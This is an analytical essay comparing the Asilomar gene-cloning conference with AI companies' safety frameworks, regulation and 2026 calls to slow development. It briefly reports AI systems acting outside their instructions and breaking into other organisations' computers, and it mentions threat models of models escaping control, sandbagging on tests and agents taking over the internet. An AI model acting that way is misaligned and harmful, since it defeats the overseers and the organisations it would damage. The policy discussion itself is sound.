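AI developers have much better evidence than the biologists at Asilomar had. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, whereas nobody in 1975 could measure how dangerous monkey DNA was in *E. coli*. Developers also put deliberate attacks with weapons near the top of their lists of hazards, a subject that David Baltimore kept off the Asilomar agenda.

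AI developers usually learn the hazard grade of their work later than biologists did. A biologist knew before starting an experiment that the DNA came from a mouse, and could look up what kind of laboratory the experiment required. A developer can forecast what a model will be able to do, but has to train it to find out. By then the company has paid for the training and has a product it wants to sell.

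The review is also weaker than it was in 1976. The NIH panels that checked a researcher's estimate then consisted mostly of other scientists, but they did not work for the applicant. At an AI company, the executives who approve the risk assessment are also responsible for the business.

### What Anthropic borrowed from biosafety

Anthropic originally sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the 2024 version, describes them as "Inspired by Biosafety Levels", the four grades that microbiology laboratories use. ASL-1 was for systems with very basic abilities, such as chess programs, and higher levels required stricter safeguards.

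The biosafety levels come only partly from Asilomar. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control set out the modern levels in a joint manual in 1984, and they resemble the P1 to P4 laboratories in the 1976 NIH guidelines. But the equipment, the procedures and the government's five classes of pathogen were all older than those guidelines. The conference and the guidelines mainly added the idea of using graded containment for organisms that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Anthropic needed that idea more than the laboratory equipment, because it too was preparing for dangers that had not yet appeared.

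In its current policy, Anthropic uses the levels only to name protections it already has. It still describes its safeguards against biological weapons as ASL-3. It no longer uses numbered levels to define what more capable models will need, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Instead, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk.

NIH specified the tests for an EK3 host before anyone had built one, so researchers who wanted to clone monkey DNA knew what they were waiting for. Anthropic, by contrast, left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined from the beginning. Asking for a strong argument probably suits a technology that changes every few months better than setting tests in advance, but honest people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes this in its policy and would like third parties to judge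 such arguments eventually.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to release a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or already had the stronger protections. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

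Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue with weak safeguards, those others set the pace of development and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that governments have acted slowly and that no single company can put some of the strongest safeguards in place. It cites the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" in a report.

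Anthropic had expected the thresholds to be clearer. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because better models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic will no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one as good. This summary is roughly right, but it omits two promises in the policy. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. In April 2026 it added that it remains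 free to pause in other circumstances, as any company is, but the earlier policy had required it to pause.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group in Oxford, considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes later cooperation harder.

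Anthropic's argument about competition has some force. A company that stops alone can't stop its rivals, and the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 didn't face a competitor worth a trillion dollars. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and none of them will stop if they all do.

The change also differs from the loosening of the NIH guidelines, which NIH relaxed because scientists had come to think the danger was smaller. Anthropic relaxed its promise after learning that it would be hard to keep, while warning that more capable models would bring greater risks.

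### Moving a threshold and meeting it

Anthropic has revised some of its thresholds as well as its promises. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a third-party record of company policies, the CB-2 threshold previously described a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May 2026, a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist to meet it. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made such a team much faster without being able to replace a specialist could have met the old description and not the new one.

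The threshold for automated research has changed more often. Under the current text, Anthropic reaches it if AI could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. The second test is met if the company makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two, and AI plausibly caused a substantial part of that doubling. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in one year.

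In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI merely kept progress steady by offsetting other causes of a slowdown. It wants the threshold to mark the start of a self-reinforcing process, which steady progress would not necessarily show. The reasoning is sensible, but the company made the change a few months before it had to say whether it had crossed the threshold.

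That August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

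METR also made a broader estimate for October. Its best guess was a doubling, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own AI, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the findings. METR had spent 11 weeks studying internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic, but METR could not make Anthropic act on the disagreement.

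Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It did not name the models or publish the forecasts. The day before the filing, it had reported that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements could be true, because the policy lets Anthropic count expected progress as well as observed progress.

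The difference could affect whether Anthropic must obtain an outside review. It must do so when a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the report omits important information. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold only through a forecast, it is unclear whether any existing model triggers the requirement.

### Harms outside the frameworks

Both companies deliberately limit their frameworks to the most severe harms. Anthropic writes that it cares about other risks too, and it addresses those through its usage rules and research on AI's effects on society. It wants this policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. That is reasonable for a policy under which a company may have to stop a product launch. A company couldn't practically hold back every model that might worsen unemployment or bias, because there would be no agreed point at which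 to release one.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives more detailed criteria. To count as a tracked category, a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm should be sudden or irreversible. Using these criteria, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and planned to handle it through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It listed nuclear and radiological dangers, and models that deliberately underperform on tests, for further research.

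The requirement that a risk be measurable resembles the RAC's reason for its EK2 threshold. In both cases the practical reason is good, because nobody can enforce a threshold they can't test. But the requirement favours dangers for which a test already exists, and a gradual change in what people believe may do great harm without ever producing a clear test result.

This selection is less drastic than Asilomar's. Baltimore announced that the conference would not deal with weapons and, as far as the record shows, had no other forum in mind for them. OpenAI named other policies that would cover persuasion, but those are still its own and do not commit it to holding back a model that proves too persuasive.

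### From company policy to law

The biologists' hazard classes became official within sixteen months of the conference. AI companies' frameworks have taken longer to influence official rules. Anthropic says that the principles behind these frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that all three have developers write and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but its policy came before all three and closely resembles them.

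People outside the companies helped write these rules. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the EU code, and companies, academics and campaign groups commented on it. At Asilomar, by contrast, most of the people who proposed the rules would also have to follow them.

SB 53 covers familiar hazards, namely models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit serious crimes such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developers' control. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophe" more loosely in its policy and addresses the legal definition in a separate document.

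The EU code names four risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that covers all four and explains how the company's practices match the code and the Californian law. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its main framework a year earlier, but it included manipulation in this document, which it wrote for regulators. NIH had similarly added deliberate release to the biologists' list.

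SB 53 also requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, protects employees who report dangers, and lets the attorney general seek fines from companies that break their own published frameworks. These rules make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its promises. But the law does not set the capability thresholds. Under the law, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so Anthropic could presumably have dropped its pledge to pause in much the same way.

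NIH made the hazard grades official in June 1976. After that, a biologist with an NIH grant who thought P3 containment was excessive for mouse DNA had to persuade someone else to change the rule. California law, by contrast, sets the format of AI companies' frameworks but leaves most of the grading to the companies.

Anthropic's chief executive now wants legislators to go further. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. To set such limits, legislators would have to define how much acceleration is too much, and Anthropic revised its own definition of this twice between April and July.

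## What is Asilomar used to argue for and against AI self-governance?

Amodei's proposal for a law followed his essay of 12 September 2026, in which he asked companies and governments to slow AI development together. Within weeks journalists were comparing it with Asilomar, as others had compared earlier AI proposals. They drew different lessons. Some cite Asilomar as proof that rivals can agree to be careful without ruining their field. Critics of the technology industry treat it as a warning about experts who decide which questions count. Others admire what the biologists did but doubt that AI companies could repeat it, because the biologists faced an easier task.

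### Rivals can agree, and precautions need not stop progress

Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, treats the AI race as a collective action problem in which no company wants to slow down unless the others do too, because it fears being left behind. His report for NPR's economics programme Planet Money presents Asilomar as a time when biologists faced a similar problem and solved it.

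Some invented numbers show why the problem is hard. Two companies each choose whether to pause or continue, and the table gives the first company's score:

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The company continues | 4 | 1 |

The company scores one point more by continuing, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both continue and score 1, although both would have scored 3 if they had paused. A promise to pause doesn't change these scores, so each company has a reason to break it. Now suppose that a company loses 2 points if it continues, whether through a fine, a lost grant or the contempt of its colleagues. Continuing then scores 2 if the rival pauses and −1 if the rival continues, compared with 3 and 0 for pausing, so pausing is better in both cases.

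In 1974 the penalty for breaking the pause came mostly from colleagues, since nearly everyone in the field knew the people who had signed the Berg letter. The biologists were also less tempted to break it, because they expected a decision on the deferred experiments within months and few of them stood to make a fortune by doing the experiments first. Fountain's comparison is therefore partly fair, but the biologists had an easier problem to solve. Their pause shows that competitors can agree to wait when they lose little by waiting and would be embarrassed to break the agreement.

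Abiri (2025), a law professor, focuses more on whether precautions stop progress. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race. One argument for that belief is that researchers can learn to make advanced AI safe only by experimenting on the most advanced models, so rules that delay those models also delay safety research. Abiri answers that researchers with full access to current models still struggle to fix known failures such as deception. He thinks compulsory tests and staged releases would let them study the models in a more orderly way.

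He cites Asilomar as an example of risky research that continued productively under controls, without a documented public health incident. He uses it to argue for government oversight, even though the scientists wrote the first rules themselves. This is consistent, because if research can stay productive under precautions, it can do so whether a scientist or an official wrote them. For the same reason, his argument gives no particular support to self-governance.

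The history partly supports Abiri. Gene cloning flourished, but NIH substantially relaxed its rules for the first time two and a half years after issuing them, and most of the research since then has taken place under looser ones. The record therefore shows that a field can survive a few years of strict rules. It provides much less evidence about rules that have to become stricter over time, which AI may need if the models become more dangerous.

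In *Scientific slop*, an article about AI in genetics research, Greenbaum (2026) gives a less encouraging reason for the relaxation, writing that the containment rules gave way within a decade "as competitive pressures mounted". If that were the whole explanation, Asilomar would be an example of restraint that failed under competition. Biologists did lobby for looser rules, and companies were racing to clone valuable genes. But specialists in infection had also concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium could not start an epidemic, which Greenbaum's sentence omits.

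Abiri has better evidence from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in the decade after 2012, while the number of approvals rose. He credits fixed deadlines, clear standards of evidence and enough money for the reviewers. The agency kept reviewing drugs and did so faster, whereas NIH sped up cloning mostly by exempting it from oversight.

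Ten months is still a long time in AI, though. Abiri himself reports that a compulsory security assessment in China held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE-Bot, for roughly six months. He mentions this to show that Chinese companies are regulated too, which is a good point against the view that only Western companies would slow down. It is also the kind of delay AI companies complain about. He accepts that badly designed rules can be costly, and cites American banking reforms that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

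Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) makes a similar case from what happened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, after Asilomar. According to the article, biotechnology companies settled there because the city's citizens' review board had given them clear rules, and the Kendall Square neighbourhood became famous for innovation. The article goes further than Abiri by claiming that regulation built the industry. Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, and one city's success can't show how much the rules contributed, but it is decent evidence that they did not drive the companies away.

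### Experts can turn a public question into a technical one

Green (2021) argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that people should stop admiring Asilomar. In his account, the organisers kept the most controversial uses of genetic engineering off the agenda so that scientists would look united and responsible. They presented what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss, which gave Congress and the public less reason to think the decision was theirs. Historians of the conference had already said much of this. Green added the argument that technology companies and computer scientists do the same thing when they write about ethics.

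An example Green cites for another purpose helps illustrate his point. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Engineers can treat this as a fault and adjust the software until the error rates match. But somebody also has to decide whether courts should use predictions of future crime at all, and engineers have no special authority on that. If a company announces that it has made its algorithm fair, people may not notice that nobody has asked them whether courts should use such predictions.

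Green's closest parallel to Asilomar is a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed to write guidelines on AI. Four were ethicists, and many came from industry. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should permit. He says that industry representatives had them removed because they wanted a more positive vision. Green compares this with the exclusion of biological weapons and human genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975. If Metzinger is right, the conflict of interest looks worse in the European case, because the people who removed the limits worked for companies that might have had to obey them. But Metzinger was a disappointed member of the group, and Green gives only his account of the episode.

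Green also quotes an earlier study's conclusion that "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar". Berg more or less admitted part of this when he recalled, in a passage Guttinger quotes, that researchers feared a public debate would put "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Still, people can write sensible rules for selfish reasons, and the containment rules seem to have been at least strict enough for ordinary cloning. Green's objection is about who lost the chance to decide, so it would stand even if every scientist at Asilomar had acted selflessly.

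Scientists often defend self-governance by saying that nobody else knows enough. In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, an interview study, one respondent said that self-government is "really our only option" because the people who understand the policy problems are the ones doing the research. Another, who works on biotechnology, complained that scientists had no great desire to govern themselves but could not get anyone else to do it. But an AI expert in the same study compared giving control to the people with the expertise to putting foxes in charge of a chicken coop.

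This is a good argument for consulting researchers, whom Green gives no reason to exclude, but a poor one for letting them choose the questions. The Cambridge board questioned scientists on both sides for months without letting either side decide. Observer calls for a similar approach to AI, with citizens' assemblies in town halls and libraries, and notes that Ireland used such assemblies to settle its disputes over abortion and same-sex marriage.

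But Observer also notes that the Cambridge board's safeguards were strikingly similar to the scientists' own. The city had given the board a narrow question about laboratory safety, so an assembly on AI might change little unless its members could help write the question. The assembly would also have less power. Cambridge could stop Harvard from using a laboratory inside the city, but a town can do little about an AI model that a company trains in another state.

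A second reply to Green is that statements of ethics may not have held off regulation as well as he feared. The European group dropped its red lines, but the European Union still passed a sweeping AI law later. Green was writing in 2021, when companies mostly published principles and their ethics boards could not veto a product. The safety frameworks companies have written since are more specific, and OpenAI has delayed work under its own.

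In another way, Green's criticism applies more to the frameworks than to the old principles. Anthropic can test whether a model would replace a rare expert in biological weapons, but no test can settle whether a company should build such a model or who should have a say in that decision. A framework with precise thresholds can focus so much attention on the first question that people never discuss the others. That risk may be worth taking for the sake of being specific, since Green's main complaint about the principles was that they were too vague to stop anything.

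### Conditions that AI may lack

Many people who admire the conference doubt that anyone could repeat it with AI. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* (2023) relies on a 2008 essay that Berg wrote for *Nature*. Berg argued that most scientists who worked on recombinant DNA had been employed by public institutions, so they could meet and speak freely. He added that economic self-interest now affected many issues in science and technology. Quartz applied his argument to AI.

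In October 2026 the Spanish historian of science José Manuel Sánchez Ron drew a sharper contrast between Asilomar and AI in El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia*. He writes that a national academy and scientists who understood the technology led the effort in 1975, whereas the people now raising the alarm are extremely rich businessmen whose companies alone know and control the techniques they are warning about. He welcomes their proposal to slow down. His greatest fear is that business and geopolitics now dominate the development of AI.

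He is right about who can stop the work, but he slightly overstates the difference between the two cases. Stanford was seeking a patent on gene cloning during the 1974 pause, and in 2026 many AI researchers who don't run companies were also calling for restraint.

A column in an Indian newspaper, Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, gives a more systematic version of the argument. It asks why biologists managed to stop work towards mirror life, organisms built from reversed molecules, and finds five conditions:

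- the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm;
- no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability;
- the community was small enough to coordinate;
- no government had staked its competitive position on getting there first;
- the pioneers could be persuaded to give up their own work.

The columnist thinks the moratorium might have failed if any of the five conditions had been missing, and that AI meets none of them. Yet the column also presents Asilomar as a forerunner, and the biologists of 1974 did not meet all five either. They disagreed about whether the harm was serious, and their plan for resuming work depended on being able to contain it. Companies were already interested in the technique, and the Soviet Union was secretly using it to develop weapons. Laboratories still seem to have observed the moratorium.

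The five conditions may well matter for a permanent ban, which the mirror-life researchers want, but a seven-month pause evidently doesn't need all of them. It is therefore more useful to ask how each difference between biology and AI would affect an agreement than to count the conditions AI fails.

### Few companies, many employees

Michael Rogers, a journalist who reported from Asilomar for *Rolling Stone*, compares the two fields in the Los Angeles Times' *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (2023). He counts hundreds of AI companies, from tiny startups to multinationals, and thinks none is as easy to regulate as a university. Quartz says a handful of powerful companies drive generative AI. Both can be right, because many companies use or adapt AI models but very few can train the most capable ones.

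A pause on training the most capable models would therefore need fewer signatures than the biologists needed. The biologists took thirteen months to get from the first alarm at the 1973 Gordon Conference to the Berg letter. *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown* (Bond, 2026) describes how Altman, Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google largely agreed with Amodei within a weekend. Agreeing online is much easier than stopping work, but a group this small can at least find out quickly whether everyone is willing to stop.

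This advantage might not last through a long pause. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If the leaders stopped for a year, companies too far behind to include at the start might catch up, and the leaders would then need their agreement too.

Private employment matters because it changes who can stop an experiment. Berg could give up his project in 1971 without asking permission. An AI researcher who thinks a training run is dangerous can object, but can do little except leave if nobody is persuaded. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Objecting from inside can also be risky. According to Green, Google tried to make Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell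 and their co-authors retract a paper on the harms of large language models, and fired Gebru and Mitchell, who had led its ethics research.

The chief executive of an AI company can halt work across the whole company, which no professor in 1974 could do across a university. Private employment takes the decision to halt work away from most of the people who understand it and gives it to a few who could act quickly, though it is unclear what would make them want to.

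### Money and enforcement

NIH could make biologists follow the rules because it paid for their research. Rogers notes that versions of its guidelines still apply to every research organisation that takes federal money. They also affect commercial biotechnology indirectly, because companies depend on federally funded science for new ideas. NIH imposed what the invented table shows as a 2-point penalty for continuing.

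The NIH could withhold grants from the researchers it funded, but no public agency has that kind of hold on a company that pays for its models out of revenue and private investment. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases. It is not absolute, since the NIH guidelines did not bind private companies in 1976 either, and most of those companies seem to have followed them. But companies were a small part of the field then, and in AI they are the main source of concern.

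Greenbaum argues that restraint works only when people have a substitute for the technology, when they gain little by defying it, or when regulators can control a bottleneck. He says AI meets none of these conditions because it has so many uses and its results spread as soon as they are published. He is writing about geneticists who use AI, though, and his argument is hard to dispute in their case.

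Training a leading model is different because it takes enormous computing power. Abiri cites a proposal that companies that rent out this power should keep records of their customers, verify what they are doing and help to enforce rules. These companies would be a narrow point of the kind Greenbaum has in mind. Biologists had nothing like it, since anybody with a bench and some enzymes could join pieces of DNA. But some AI developers, such as Google, own their data centres and would have to report on themselves. Such controls would also do little about a model already in circulation.

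### Rivalry and secrecy

Commercial pressure in 1975 came mostly from hopes of future profit. AI companies now have customers and investors, and may lose both if they wait. According to Bond, Altman told *Fortune* in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay its planned public share sale. The delay may have eased the pressure on OpenAI to grow quickly, but it is weak evidence of sacrifice because companies also postpone share sales for ordinary business reasons.

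Rivalry between countries is harder for companies to deal with on their own. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while nation states made the Biological Weapons Convention. The scientists could settle the laboratory rules without an agreement between Washington and Moscow. They also did not know about the Soviet weapons programme. If they had, some would presumably have asked why they should wait while the Soviet Union went ahead.

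AI developers hear that question constantly. In *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down after recent safety concerns*, Ruwitch (2026) reports that President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. China may be more open to a slowdown than this suggests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Ruwitch that Chinese companies would follow their government's lead, and that the government's "worst nightmare" was a Chinese model attacking a critical Chinese system. But Ruwitch also reports that Beijing sees itself as an underdog in AI, which could make it wary of any agreement that froze the existing order.

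Abiri responds to the fear of China by arguing that a technical lead is worth little if it disappears within months. A country that gives up its safety rules to gain such a lead soon has neither the rules nor the lead. This is a strong argument against abolishing rules to gain speed. It gives less support to a pause by one side, since a pause of a few months would use up a lead of the same length.

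Secrecy makes all of this worse, because few developers want to keep an agreement that rivals may be secretly breaking. A biologist who broke the 1974 pause to get ahead would have wanted to publish the result, which would have revealed the violation. An AI company, however, can profit from a model without explaining how it built the model. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld details of the training, citing both competition and safety. The safety reason has some basis, since some details could help people build dangerous systems, but outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

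Outsiders may not know that an AI experiment is taking place. The biologists also kept secrets, including Stanford's patent application, but that secret concerned who would profit from the experiments.

### Hazards that people have already seen

AI developers now have one clear advantage over the biologists of 1975, who had to persuade one another to take precautions against an accident that had never happened. In 2026 several AI companies reported that their systems had acted outside their instructions, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. These incidents show, without any need for analogy, that this can happen, and engineers can study how it happened.

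Rogers was more relaxed in 2023. He suggested that the history of genetic engineering gave people some time to think, because genes had turned out to be much more complicated than anyone expected. He argued that AI could cause human extinction only if it became conscious and so able to ignore its creators' wishes, which he thought was a long way off. The incidents of 2026 undermine the claim that AI must be conscious to ignore its creators' wishes, because the systems did things nobody had told them to do, and no one had established that they were conscious. Those incidents were still far from causing human extinction, and Rogers may yet be right that it is a long way off.

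The worst fears about AI are still forecasts. Ruwitch reports Amodei's worry that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. A break-in at one company makes such a takeover easier to imagine but does not show how likely it is. AI developers therefore have real evidence about smaller accidents but rely mostly on judgement about catastrophic ones.

The evidence seems to have changed some minds. Mint describes the founders of AI companies at the time of the 2023 pause letter as "going hell for leather", but by September 2026 several of them were asking for a slower pace. Mint's last condition, that the pioneers can be persuaded to hold back, looks less hopeless than it did, although a founder can ask everyone to slow down without giving up their own work.

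### What the companies offered in 2026

The Berg letter named two types of experiment, and its signers stopped doing them. Anthropic's immediate step in September 2026 was instead to promise to bring in independent evaluators who would work inside the company and check its safety measures. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Bond notes that Musk, Nadella and Hassabis expressed agreement without making specific commitments.

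Embedded evaluators are a sensible answer to secrecy, and the biologists agreed on nothing comparable in 1975. If every leading developer had them and they could report what they found, each company could be more confident that the others were keeping an agreement. But an evaluator who discovers a breach still needs somebody to act on it, and METR, for example, had no power to overrule Anthropic. In the table, evaluators would help the players see each other's moves but wouldn't change the scores.

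The White House accord of 29 September did not change them much either. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed it, and that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it might be somewhat embarrassed, as a biologist would have been in 1974, but the rewards for breaking it are far larger.

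In October about 400 scientists signed a letter calling voluntary commitments insufficient. The history of Asilomar gives them some support. The biologists' voluntary arrangement had to last only sixteen months before NIH attached rules to its grants, so nobody found out whether it would have survived for years without them. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* offers a later example from the made-to-order DNA business, where an international consortium of suppliers sets its own standards. The consortium is largely voluntary and covers only around 80 per cent of orders, which is not very reassuring if the rare customer who means harm can go to a supplier outside it.

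Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told Ruwitch that the companies "can only be so effective on their own" and needed government support. Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that companies could start on them at once, while a law takes time and may never pass. Congress passed none of its recombinant DNA bills in the 1970s. The reply is reasonable as long as nobody treats the commitments as a reason to stop working on legislation.

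The usual comparisons of Asilomar and AI also tend to leave out the biologists' fear of Congress, which Rogers remembers from the conference and which helped a divided meeting agree. Some members of Congress were pressing for AI legislation in September 2026, but Trump dismissed the dangers people were raising as "things that won't happen". An AI company had less reason than Berg's colleagues to expect Washington to punish it for doing too little.

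Sánchez Ron repeats a suggestion by the economist Paul Krugman that Musk and Altman came to favor restraint because they expected the Democrats to win control of the House of Representatives, and perhaps the Senate. This is speculation about motives, and the summer's break-ins explain the change at least as well. If Krugman is right, the companies were responding to the threat of a law, rather like the biologists at Asilomar, and their enthusiasm for restraint could fade if that threat did.
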